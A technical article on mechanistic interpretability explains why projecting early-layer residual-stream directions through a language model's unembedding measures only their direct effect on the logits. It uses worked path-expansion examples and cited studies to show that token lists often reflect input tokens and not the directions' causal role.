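# When vocabulary projections of early-layer directions mislead about their causal role

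## The residual stream and its projection onto the vocabulary

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the network arrives at those probabilities. This is difficult because the network's internal quantities are vectors, long lists of unlabeled numbers. In its last step, the model uses a matrix to turn a vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. One of the oldest ways to interpret a vector from an earlier point in the computation is to apply the same matrix to it, which produces a ranked list of words and takes a single matrix multiplication. Researchers use such lists to label parts of models, for example to describe a neuron as promoting weekdays or religious buildings. However, all the later layers come between an early vector and the output,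 and they may use or change the vector in ways that the list does not show.

### From tokens to scores

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model researchers used for much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix gives each token a vector (of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2), and the network then carries one vector for each position in the text.

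Nearly all current models are transformers, stacks of layers that each have an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there, and applies a fixed linear map to the sum. Only the heads move information between token positions. The MLP works on each position separately and is made of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the incoming vector and contributes a fixed vector, its output weights, multiplied by that number.

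Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector at a given position is a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's embedding, $a_k$ the output of the attention heads in layer $k$ and $m_k$ the output of its MLP. This running sum is the residual stream. The standard description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it through one linear map and writes to it by adding the output of another. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer writes the negative of it. A vector written in layer 2 is therefore available to every later layer, as well as to the final step that produces the output. In the models studied,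 the token embeddings and the output matrix mostly used a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which left most of them free for passing information between layers.

After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad \mathrm{norm}(h) = \frac{g \odot h}{\sigma(h)}, \qquad \sigma(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}$$

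Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, $g$ is a learned list of gains, one for each dimension, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This version of the final normalization is RMSNorm. GPT-2 uses an older variant, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset. The resulting scores are called logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

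The unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps a vector to a prediction of the next token; it does not undo the embedding, as its name suggests. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers and applies $W_U$ directly to the embedding. Such a model can only predict the next token from the present one, so training pushes it toward the statistics of word pairs, such as "Obama" following "Barack". Every larger transformer contains the same direct path from embedding to output, so even at the bottom of the network, the tokens that $W_U$ scores highly need not resemble the token the vector came from.

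### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

In 2020 a blogger writing under the name nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's output step to the residual stream at intermediate layers, as though each of them were the last, and called the method the logit lens:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The intermediate distributions often made sense, and over the layers they converged on the model's final answer, in many cases well before the last layer. The post described a typical progression from shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech, to better ones, but noted that the very early layers often gave nonsense. Northeastern University's *Week 1* course notes (2026) give a cleaner example. After "Miles Davis plays the", the top token is "thing", then "jazz", then "horn" twice, then "trumpet".

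Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), describe the lens as taking the sum that makes up the final residual state and setting every term after layer $\ell$ to zero. They also found it less reliable than the GPT-2 results had suggested. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favored some vocabulary items over others up to the last layers, and it had trouble eliciting predictions from BLOOM and OPT-125M. Early layers remain a problem in more recent work. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), trace the problem to the assumption that representations use the same coordinates at every depth, and propose a corrected lens that first applies the average effect of the later layers.

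The second method keeps to the final layer and splits the result into parts. Because the final residual state is a sum, each logit is a sum too, with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP. Direct logit attribution (DLA) reads off the term that belongs to one component. In practice researchers prefer to score a pair of tokens, say "church" against "school", since softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits, and the difference between two logits is exactly the difference between the two log-probabilities. Write $u_y$ for the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $y$. The contribution of a component with output $c$ to the preference for $y$ over $y'$ is then

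$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{w \cdot c}{\sigma(h_L)}, \qquad w = g \odot (u_y - u_{y'})$$

The denominator depends on the whole final state, so removing one component would change it and rescale every other contribution. The usual remedy is to freeze it at the value it took when the model processed the prompt, which makes the calculation linear. Suppose a head's output has a dot product of 6 with the "church minus school" direction $w$, and the frozen denominator is 4. The head then contributes 1.5 logits, which multiplies the odds of "church" over "school" by about 4.5.

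Direct logit attribution (DLA) accounts for the output logits very accurately. In a worked example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions of the embedding and all the layers add up to within 0.04 logits of the true margin of 4.31. The same example shows that a small total doesn't necessarily mean little activity. DLA attributes only 0.7 logits to the final layer, but breaking that figure down by concept shows that a group of features related to verifying and checking contributes 3.5 logits, most of which other features cancel.

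DLA also credits only the component that wrote the vector the unembedding reads, so an early head that finds the relevant example in the prompt and passes it to a later head can score close to zero. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses an exact decomposition of this kind to find which heads write the answer when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Fourteen heads account for half of the direct swing toward the answer in a Qwen model, and eight do in SmolLM3. Because this method leaves out the source of the information, the paper separately traces how earlier parts of the network pass it on.

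### What people project

The same matrix multiplication serves for three rather different objects, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The logit lens takes as input a whole residual state, $h_\ell$, at one position on one prompt. This state contains everything written to the residual stream at that position so far, and its readout is a provisional prediction of the next token.

DLA takes a single component's output on one prompt and gives a value in logits. We can compare the sign and size of this value with those of other components on the same prompt.

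The remaining object is a fixed direction, which exists without any prompt. For example, a neuron's output weights are part of the trained model, and the prompt affects only how strongly the neuron adds them to the stream. Researchers have projected these weights since the early 2020s, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the output vectors of MLP layers often promote recognizable concepts when projected this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, includes the projection of features from sparse dictionary learning in the same family of methods.

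Those features need a word of explanation, since much current work is about them. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, which it can do as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the concepts. It is a small two-layer network that takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and learns to rebuild it as

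$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and nearly all the coefficients $f_i(x)$ are zero on any given input. Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called the feature's decoder vector, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active the feature is. To find out what a feature stands for, a researcher can look at the texts on which it is active. The researcher can also multiply $d_i$ by the unembedding and read the top of the list.

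A fixed direction alone does not provide all the information that DLA uses. Without a prompt, there is no final state, so there is no $\sigma(h_L)$ to divide by and no activation to show how much of the direction is present. The tokens can still be ranked, because dividing every score by the same positive number does not change their order. The list can therefore place "church" above "chapel", but it cannot show whether the direction ever changes the odds of "church" by an amount that matters. Ranking tokens this way remains common, sometimes in corrected form. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for example, ranks the vocabulary against a direction and reports the highest and lowest tokens, using the lens of Gurnee and colleagues in place of the plain unembedding.

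Some of the confidence in reading weights as tokens comes from a setting where it was fully justified. Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they set normalization aside. In their one-layer models, each attention head's output goes directly to the unembedding, so if we know which earlier token a head attends to, multiplying the matrices gives the head's entire effect on the logits. They could see, for instance, that a head attending from "in" back to "keep" raises the score of "mind". They could also predict the model's mistakes, since a head that supports both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also somewhat support "keep in bay". In a model with dozens of layers, the same multiplication correctly gives the effect along only one of a great many paths.

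### Direct, indirect and total effect

Researchers describe what the other paths contribute using three terms from causal inference, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines for transformers. All three describe what happens to the model's output on a given prompt when someone changes one component's output, for example by replacing it with zeros.

The total effect of altering a component is the change in the output when every later layer receives the altered stream and responds to it. The direct effect is the change in the output when the experimenter alters the component but holds every other component at its value from the original run, so that the alteration can reach the output only along the residual connection. The indirect effect is the part that travels through later components. To measure it, the experimenter leaves the component as it was and gives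 the later ones the values they would have taken had it changed.

Suppose that zeroing a head in layer 3 lowers the margin of "church" over "school" by 2 logits (the total effect), but by only 0.3 when all later components are held fixed (the direct effect). The other 1.7 come from later heads and MLPs, whose outputs change when the layer-3 head's output is removed. The two parts add up to the total because the final state is a sum, provided that the final scale stays frozen. They can have opposite signs, as when a head pushes "church" up by 0.3 along the residual connection while the layers that read its output push "church" down by more.

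A component directly affects only the prediction at its own token position, because residual connections pass information between layers but not between positions. In "On Sunday the family walked to the", a feature active on "Sunday" has no direct effect on the prediction of the word after the final "the". It can still affect that prediction strongly, but only if an attention head moves the information to the final position.

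McGrath and colleagues show that projecting a component's output through the unembedding, with the normalization scale frozen, gives its direct effect on the logits. Sharkey and colleagues add that the logit lens cannot measure the indirect effect, which requires intervening on the running model. This hardly matters for a component in the last layer, because almost nothing comes after it. It matters more for an SAE feature in layer 3 of a forty-layer model, which can also affect the output through the many layers that follow. Multiplying the feature's decoder vector by $W_U$ might rank "church", "chapel" and "parish" highest, and a researcher might then label it a "church feature" without having shown that it makes the model output "church".

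## What a direct projection measures and what it leaves out

In a forty-layer model, thirty-seven layers lie between a "church feature" in layer 3 and the output. Multiplying the feature's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives the effect the feature would have on the logits if none of those layers responded to it. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the projection omits any changes the feature causes in those outputs.

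### The path expansion

Call each attention part and each MLP a block, and number the blocks that come after the direction from 1 to $n$. A block that receives $h$ adds some vector $f_k(h)$, so it turns $h$ into $h + f_k(h)$. Now let an early component add a vector $c$ to the stream, and compare this run with one in which the component adds nothing. The later blocks receive different inputs in the two runs and may therefore write different outputs. The final states differ by

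$$\Delta h_L = c + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[f_k(x_k) - f_k(x'_k)\right]$$

where $x_k$ is the input to block $k$ with the component present and $x'_k$ its input without it. This holds however large $c$ is. The first term travels along the residual connection and produces the direct effect, while the differences in brackets produce the indirect effect.

A later block may respond to $c$ itself or to what another block did in response to $c$, and the sum above lumps the two together. For a small change we can separate them. The response of block $k$ is then roughly a matrix $J_k$ times the change in its input. This matrix is the block's Jacobian, which lists how fast each output number changes with each input number. Since the block also lets the incoming change through, its whole effect is to multiply that change by $I + J_k$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Over all the later blocks this gives

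$$\Delta h_L \approx (I+J_n)\cdots(I+J_1)\,c = c + \sum_{k} J_k c + \sum_{j<k} J_k J_j c + \cdots$$

Each term on the right corresponds to a path from the component to the final state that either bypasses or passes through each block. Direct projection applies $W_U$ to $c$ alone, so it keeps only the path that bypasses every block.

Elhage and colleagues call this step the path expansion trick. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path. In their toy models, they could write out every path from the weights and the attention patterns. In a full model, $h$ has to stand for the vectors at all token positions together, because a change at one position can affect later positions through attention.

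### A worked example

Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions and no normalization. The first number is the score of token A, and the second is the score of token B. An early component writes $(1, 0)$. A single later block receives $(x_1, x_2)$ and adds $(-0.9x_1,\ 2x_1)$, which cancels most of the first number and adds twice its original value to the second.

Direct projection of the component gives A +1 and B 0. When the model runs, the later block receives $(1, 0)$ and adds $(-0.9, 2)$, which makes the final state $(0.1, 2)$. Without the component, the final state would be $(0, 0)$, so the total effect is A +0.1 and B +2. The component therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by about 0.15, whereas the factor calculated from the projection is about 2.7.

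Even so, the projection is arithmetically correct. Suppose we remove the component but hold the later block's output at $(-0.9, 2)$, as the definition of the direct effect requires. The final state moves from $(0.1, 2)$ to $(-0.9, 2)$, so A loses exactly 1 and B doesn't change. Direct logit attribution (DLA) for the whole network also adds up. It assigns +1 for A to the early component, and −0.9 for A and +2 for B to the later block. The later block gets all the credit for B, although it writes nothing unless the early component has written first.

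A second block identical to the first gives four paths:

| Path of the vector (1, 0) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Past both blocks | +1 | 0 |
| Through the first block only | −0.9 | +2 |
| Through the second block only | −0.9 | +2 |
| Through both blocks | +0.81 | −1.8 |
| Total | +0.01 | +2.2 |

The direct projection is still the top row, unchanged, although the component's total effect on A has shrunk to a hundredth of the projected value.

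### How many paths there are, and how much they carry

Each later block doubles the number of paths to the output, because a path can either go through the block or skip it. An MLP in layer 39 of a 40-layer model has two blocks after it, so it has four paths to the output. An MLP in layer 3 has 74 blocks after it and about $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ paths, and the projection includes only one of them.

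The projection may miss less than the number of paths suggests, because most of those paths may carry very little. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested this on image classifiers. In a network of 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths ran through 19 to 35 blocks. But the gradient that reached the input along a single path fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it, and paths through more than about 20 blocks contributed hardly any. Deleting one block removes half of all the paths, yet it usually barely changed the network's accuracy. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that, in a two-layer language model, paths through two attention heads one after another did little to reduce prediction error, though they expected such paths to matter more in larger models.

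Even if short paths dominate, the projection still leaves out many of them. After the layer-3 MLP, 74 paths go through exactly one later block and 2,701 go through exactly two, and the projection includes none of these. Measurements suggest that the omitted paths matter. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style language model on 1,209 factual prompts. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while for the very last layers only the direct effect was substantial.

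### Approximations inside the projection

Even as a measure of the direct effect, the projection depends on choices that papers do not always state. The best known is freezing the normalization scale. In the earlier "church" and "school" example, the head contributed 1.5 logits, a dot product of 6 divided by a frozen scale of 4. If the dot product for the whole final state is 20, and removing the head lowers the scale from 4 to 3.8, the margin drops from 20/4 = 5 to 14/3.8 ≈ 3.7, a change of about 1.3 logits rather than 1.5.

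Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this discrepancy in GPT-2 Small. For every attention head, on 1,000 text sequences, they compared DLA with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state and recomputed the scale. On average, DLA differed from that change by 49% of the change's size. In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the discrepancy was zero. Whether the 49% is an error depends on how the direct effect is defined, since McGrath and colleagues hold the scale constant when they derive it. The discrepancy is large enough that a paper should state which definition it uses. It should often be smaller for a difference between two logits, because part of the rescaling is common to both.

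Holding the LayerNorm scale fixed sometimes hides almost all of a neuron's effect. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, with large output weights that raise or lower all logits by about the same amount. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a token list for such a neuron shows nothing informative. But when Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of any one of three such neurons with its average, the model's prediction error rose. The same replacement had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, because these neurons work by changing the scale that the projection holds fixed.

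Two recent papers handle normalization differently. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) includes the learned gains, freezes the scale at its value from the original run, and calls the result an approximation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) leaves normalization out of its formula and calls each term a direct contribution. Omitting the gains can reorder a token list because they stretch some dimensions more than others, whereas omitting the frozen scale only changes the units.

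A projected score also has to be compared with something. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and a direction adds 3 to "church", 2 to "school" and −2 to "river". The direction promotes "school" if we use the raw scores, and it still does if we subtract the vocabulary average, as McGrath and colleagues do, which leaves "school" with +1. Relative to "church", however, "school" loses 1. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) accordingly treats a positive difference between two tokens' scores as evidence only that a component promotes one token more than the other. The projection also implicitly compares the component's output with a vector of zeros. If an experimenter instead replaces that output with its value from another prompt, the direct effect is the difference between the projections of the original and replacement outputs. This equals the original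 projection only when the replacement adds nothing to the token's score.

Applying the final normalization to a direction by itself causes a different problem. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) writes the formula for direct logit attribution (DLA) this way, applying LayerNorm to one component's output before the unembedding. Taken literally, the formula divides the component by its own scale instead of the final state's. A component with a scale of 0.5 in a final state with a scale of 10 would then look twenty times as strong as it is, and the components' scores would no longer add up to the logits. This error doesn't change the token ranking under RMSNorm, but it may under LayerNorm, because the learned offset isn't rescaled along with the component. There is no correct scale to use instead for a bare decoder vector, which the model never normalizes alone.

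### Does the additive stream justify the projection?

In an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt argues that the linearity of the residual stream does not by itself justify projecting from any layer. Researchers often defend these readings by appealing to the architecture, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". Hewitt grants that a late state is a sum of everything the earlier layers wrote, each with weight 1. But adding a vector $v$ at a middle layer does not shift the late state by $v$, or by any simple function of $v$, because every later layer computes its contribution from an altered input. The MLPs and the normalization make that response nonlinear, and the attention heads also draw on other positions. Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is linear in the same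 sense, with weight 1 on its latest layer and 0 on all the earlier ones. He concludes that the logit lens cannot be assumed valid in advance and has to be justified by its results.

The path expansion supports this conclusion but suggests a different reason for it. Hewitt writes that the lens would need linearity between the middle layers and the last one, but the two-token model above is linear throughout and the projection still gets B wrong. The projection is reliable only if the paths through later blocks add up to almost nothing, at least in the dimensions that matter for the tokens in question, and linearity doesn't guarantee that. A language model is close to linear on a single input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reproduces a model's output almost exactly with a linear system, by treating the nonlinear factors as constants at the values they take on that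 input. The resulting linear map includes what the later layers compute, so it need not equal the identity.

The $J_k$ also change from prompt to prompt because the later layers are nonlinear. No single matrix can therefore represent those layers on every prompt, although the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses an average over many prompts.

The comparison with networks that lack residual connections is less convincing. Without those connections, each factor in the product is $J_k$ instead of $I + J_k$, so the product is a single path through every block. There is no direct path, so $W_U c$ corresponds to no part of the computation. In a transformer, the residual connection provides a direct path, and $W_U c$ measures only the effect along that path.

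### The logit lens as one term with a remainder

Hewitt's objection does not establish how far off a given reading is. To address this, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, write the model's output as an explicit approximation plus everything the approximation leaves out. They use jets, which are Taylor polynomials treated as functions. A jet of order 0 replaces a function with its value at a chosen base point, and a jet of order 1 also follows the function's slope there. The idea dates from a 2024 preprint, *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*.

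Let $D$ stand for the model's last step, normalization followed by unembedding. The true output is $D(h_L)$. Taking the intermediate state $h_\ell$ as the base point gives

$$D(h_L) = \underbrace{D(h_\ell)}_{\text{logit lens}} + \;\delta_0, \qquad \delta_0 = D(h_L) - D(h_\ell)$$

The logit lens is the order-0 jet, and the remainder $\delta_0$ is everything the later layers contribute. In the two-token example with one later block, the lens gives $(1, 0)$ after the early component, and the remainder is $(-0.9, 2)$. The order-1 version adds the slope of $D$ multiplied by $h_L - h_\ell$. In the example, this recovers the final logits $(0.1, 2)$ with no remainder.

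On GPT-Neo-2.7B, a 2021 model on which the logit lens is known to do poorly, Chen and colleagues found the readouts of higher-order lenses more meaningful. They suggest that these lenses may pick up indirect effects of early layers that the logit lens misses. Averaged over 100 sentences, the cosine similarity between the expansions and the true logits was mostly between 0.85 and 1. However, the order-1 correction contains $h_L - h_\ell$, the sum of what the later blocks added on that prompt. Some of that sum is a response to the early direction and some to other components, so we cannot infer from close agreement with the output how much the early direction caused.

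To separate individual paths, Chen and colleagues also expand the blocks inside the network. In a linear network, this gives exactly the sum of paths derived above. In a nonlinear network, a block's response to a sum of inputs can differ from the sum of its responses to each input. For example, a neuron that passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones outputs 1 for an input of 2 − 1, but its outputs for 2 and −1 separately add up to 2. The method therefore splits the response using adjustable weights and assigns what is left over to the remainder, which need not shrink as the order rises. So Chen and colleagues present the expansion as a way of rewriting the computation, with no guarantee that the chosen paths approximate the output well.

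They also checked some of their path readings by intervention. Short paths through nine MLPs in OLMo-7B (2024) and Llama-2-7B (2023) seemed to promote particular word endings and phrases. For instance, one early MLP in OLMo appeared to add "-ing". Removing the MLPs lowered the corresponding logits. A reading of a short path can therefore be right about a component's total effect, but here the removal was needed to establish that.

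### Where the error lies

A well-specified projection measures a component's direct effect. It is a mistake to report this as the component's total effect or its role in the model. In the one-block example, a researcher could correctly write that the early component adds 1 to A's logit along the residual connection. Writing that "the component raises A by 1" would misstate its total effect by a factor of ten. Calling it an "A component" would be worse, because its main effect is to make the later block produce B.

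McGrath and colleagues make the same point about work that interprets layers by unembedding their outputs. Such work assumes, in their words, that the direct effect is "the only meaningful effect of a layer". They give a two-line model in which this assumption fails because one component writes $x$ and a later one writes $-x$, so the direct effect is $x$ but the total effect is zero. The total effect doesn't fully describe a component's role either, because later components sometimes compensate for an ablation (self-repair). But it does test a label such as "promotes church", because it shows whether the model would be less likely to output "church" without the component.

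Refining the scale or the comparison token cannot make a projection of $c$ give that answer, because the missing terms depend on the $J_k$ and $c$ contains no information about them. The logit lens therefore cannot measure indirect effects. Sharkey and colleagues point out this limit and suggest a possible extension in which lens-like methods would project a component onto later components as well as onto the vocabulary. In the two-token model, such a method would show that the later block reads from the dimension the early component writes to, and B would appear at the next step.

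## Why early directions give readable token lists

Early directions often have readable token lists even when their effect on the output is quite different from what the lists suggest. A common reason is that the list reflects the current input token. For example, the layer-3 "church feature" may be active on "church" and have a decoder vector that resembles that token's embedding.

### How a token reaches the top of its own list

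Because the residual stream starts as the embedding of the current token, an SAE trained on early states has to rebuild that embedding along with everything else. If a feature is active only on token $t$, the best decoder vector is roughly what the states on $t$ have in common, apart from the autoencoder's constant vector:

$$d \approx e_t + q$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of $t$, and $q$ is the average of what the first layers add when they read it. Leaving normalization aside, the projection then gives each vocabulary token $s$ the score

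$$u_s \cdot d \approx u_s \cdot e_t + u_s \cdot q$$

Many models, including GPT-2 and the Gemma-2 models in the experiments below, use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, so $u_s = e_s$. The first term then measures how similar two embeddings are. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and "primary" has a similarity of 0.7 with "Primary" and 0.2 with "school". The first term gives "primary" a score of 1, "Primary" 0.7 and "school" 0.2. Unless $q$ changes the order, the list begins with spellings of "primary", with "school", a likely next word, far below them.

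A shared matrix also makes the direct path symmetric, up to the normalization scale. Because $e_s \cdot e_t = e_t \cdot e_s$, "Barack" raises the logit of "Obama" by as much as "Obama" raises the logit of "Barack". Elhage and colleagues' transformer without layers could learn which comes first only because its embedding and unembedding matrices were separate. In a model with a shared matrix, the intermediate layers have to learn the order.

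The same ambiguity affects neurons. A neuron's input weights determine which vectors activate it. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) note in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* that multiplying those weights by the embedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron responds to. In GPT-2, researchers use the same matrix to find which tokens a direction promotes. A list of related tokens can therefore describe what a neuron detects or what it writes.

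Even when the embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, training may align them. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) projected SAE decoder vectors through each matrix and had a language model describe each resulting token list. They then tested whether the descriptions predicted which texts activate the feature. In Llama-3.1 8B, which has separate matrices, 14% of the descriptions from the unembedding passed and 12% of those from the embedding did, a difference well within the error. But the test is noisy. In GPT-2 Small, which uses one matrix for both, the figures were 20% and 13%, so that gap must come from something else, such as chance or the handling of normalization.

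In another experiment, Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed more directly that a token list can describe a feature's input. They studied 1,850 "dead" SAE features in Gemma-2 2B, meaning features for which researchers have found no activating text. For each feature, they made prompts from the tokens that projection and steering had associated with it. (Steering means changing an activation while the model runs, to push its text toward a concept.) Of the features from the residual stream, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9.1% of those from MLP outputs. In 73% of the successes, a beginning-of-text marker followed by one of the tokens was enough. The test was lenient, since each feature got up to 1,600 prompts, and some prompts used tokens from the bottom of the list.

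### Spelling variants and the top twenty

Subword vocabularies contain many versions of a common word, including capitalized, all-caps and plural forms, with and without a leading space. Their embeddings are similar, so a direction close to one is usually close to the others. One Gemma-2 feature has "contact" at the top of its list, and 18 of its top 20 tokens are forms of that word, including "Kontakt" and "contacto". These 18 entries mostly repeat a single observation, so they are weaker evidence for a label than they appear.

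Looking only at the top of a long ranking also makes any direction seem more selective than it is. If a random direction's scores follow a normal distribution, the twenty highest among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens lie about 3.3 standard deviations or more above the average. With Gemma-2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the cutoff rises to almost 3.8. Some tokens will therefore always stand out, and because related tokens have similar embeddings, they may stand out together. This gives a reader who is looking for a theme many chances to find one.

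One control is to project random directions as well and have people annotate both sets of lists. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, using neurons' output weights from GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten neurons per layer, and graduate students looked for patterns covering at least four of the top 30 tokens. They drew the random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones.

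| Share of top tokens that fit a pattern | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron output weights | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole MLP outputs, without stopwords and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

Real directions give clearly more coherent token lists than random ones, so chance alone doesn't explain the lists. The difference is larger for patterns of meaning. In GPT-2, these patterns covered 24.9% of tokens for real directions and 4% for random ones. In WikiLM, the random lists contained no patterns of meaning or grammar, only names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary.

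The last row of the table shows that the coherence of a vector's token list is a poor guide to whether the model uses that vector. The whole output of an MLP is what the model adds to the residual stream, yet its token lists are less coherent than those of random vectors once stopwords and punctuation are left out.

Dar and colleagues used different controls. In GPT-2 Medium, they compared the list for each neuron's input weights with the list for its output weights, and found more overlap than when they shuffled the pairs within a layer. They also ran the model on 60 movie reviews and checked whether the lists of the most active weights covered the top tokens of the resulting residual state. The lists matched that state better than a randomly chosen one. These results show that the lists carry information about the model, but they do not distinguish detecting a word from promoting it. In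 a model with a shared matrix, a neuron that only detects a word could pass both tests.

Another control would be to shuffle the entries within each weight vector, which would keep the vector's length but destroy its direction. Dar and colleagues shuffled only the pairing. For an early feature, a more useful baseline is the embedding of the token that activates it. If that embedding alone produces nearly the same list, the projection has mainly identified the input.

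### Reading weights as tokens, from 2020 to 2024

The practice began with neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated each neuron as a small memory, with its input weights as a key that matches some pattern in the text and its output weights as the value it then adds. In layers 1 to 9 of the same 16-layer Wikipedia model used in the 2022 study, the keys mostly responded to surface patterns, often a shared last word. For example, one neuron in layer 1 was active on texts ending in "substitutes".

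They then tested whether the values predicted the next word. For each neuron, they took the text that activated it most and compared the word that followed with the top token in the projection of its output weights. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose, but only to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. They suggested that the lower layers might use a different space, and called their assumption of a shared one naive. They did not intervene on the values.

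In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues found coherent lists in every layer but intervened only on a selection of neurons. They searched the lists of a 24-layer GPT-2 for words such as "safe" and "thank", chose ten neurons, and set their activations to a high value. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, and the model became modestly worse at predicting ordinary text. All ten neurons were in layers 14 to 23, so the intervention supports reading output weights in the second half of that network but provides little evidence about the coherent lists from the first half. Even in the second half, coherence alone was not enough, since ten neurons that an automatic toxicity score had picked out as harmless reduced toxic completions only to 52.7%.

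Dar and colleagues extended the method to all the weights of attention heads and MLPs, without steering or ablating any of the weights they read. Their most practical test transferred internal states from one GPT-2 model to another through the two embedding matrices. In three of eleven attempts, the combined model classified movie reviews with about 70% accuracy, when the states came from the top layers. (Guessing would give 50%.)

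Another result fits the idea that readable lists often describe inputs. Researchers fine-tuned the last three layers of a small GPT-2 on movie reviews, then projected the weight changes onto the vocabulary. The projections often gave words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but only for weights that read from the residual stream. The lists showed no such pattern for the weights that write to it (the output weights of neurons and attention heads), even though a projection onto the output would seem most natural for those weights.

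Researchers still view neurons as memories, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). By 2023 they were also applying the same projection to SAE decoder vectors. In 2024, researchers studying layer 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small sorted features by the shape of their score distributions and found some that raise the scores of whole classes of tokens, such as verbs ending in "-ing". They relied on score statistics and on texts that activate the features, and did not use interventions to check how closely the direct effect matched the total effect.

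### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov made that comparison at every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They sampled 100 residual-stream features per layer, 2,600 in the 2B model and 4,200 in the 9B, and gave each feature two scores. Both scores use the feature's list $R$, which contains the top 20 tokens after applying the final normalization and the unembedding to its decoder vector.

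The input score measures whether the list contains the tokens that activate the feature. For each of 20 to 100 texts, the researchers took the token with the highest activation. With $T$ for the collection of these tokens, the score is the share of them that appear in $R$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in R\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether the feature makes the model produce a token on the list. The model reads "In my experience," once as usual and once with the feature's activation raised by ten times that of the strongest active feature. In each run, let $t^*$ be the token in $R$ that ranks highest in the model's output, $p(t^*)$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

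$$P = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}(t^*)}{|V|}\right) p(t^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

In the first half of both networks, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern reversed. In between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. Arad and colleagues therefore distinguish input features, whose lists match the tokens that activate them, from output features, whose lists match the tokens they promote.

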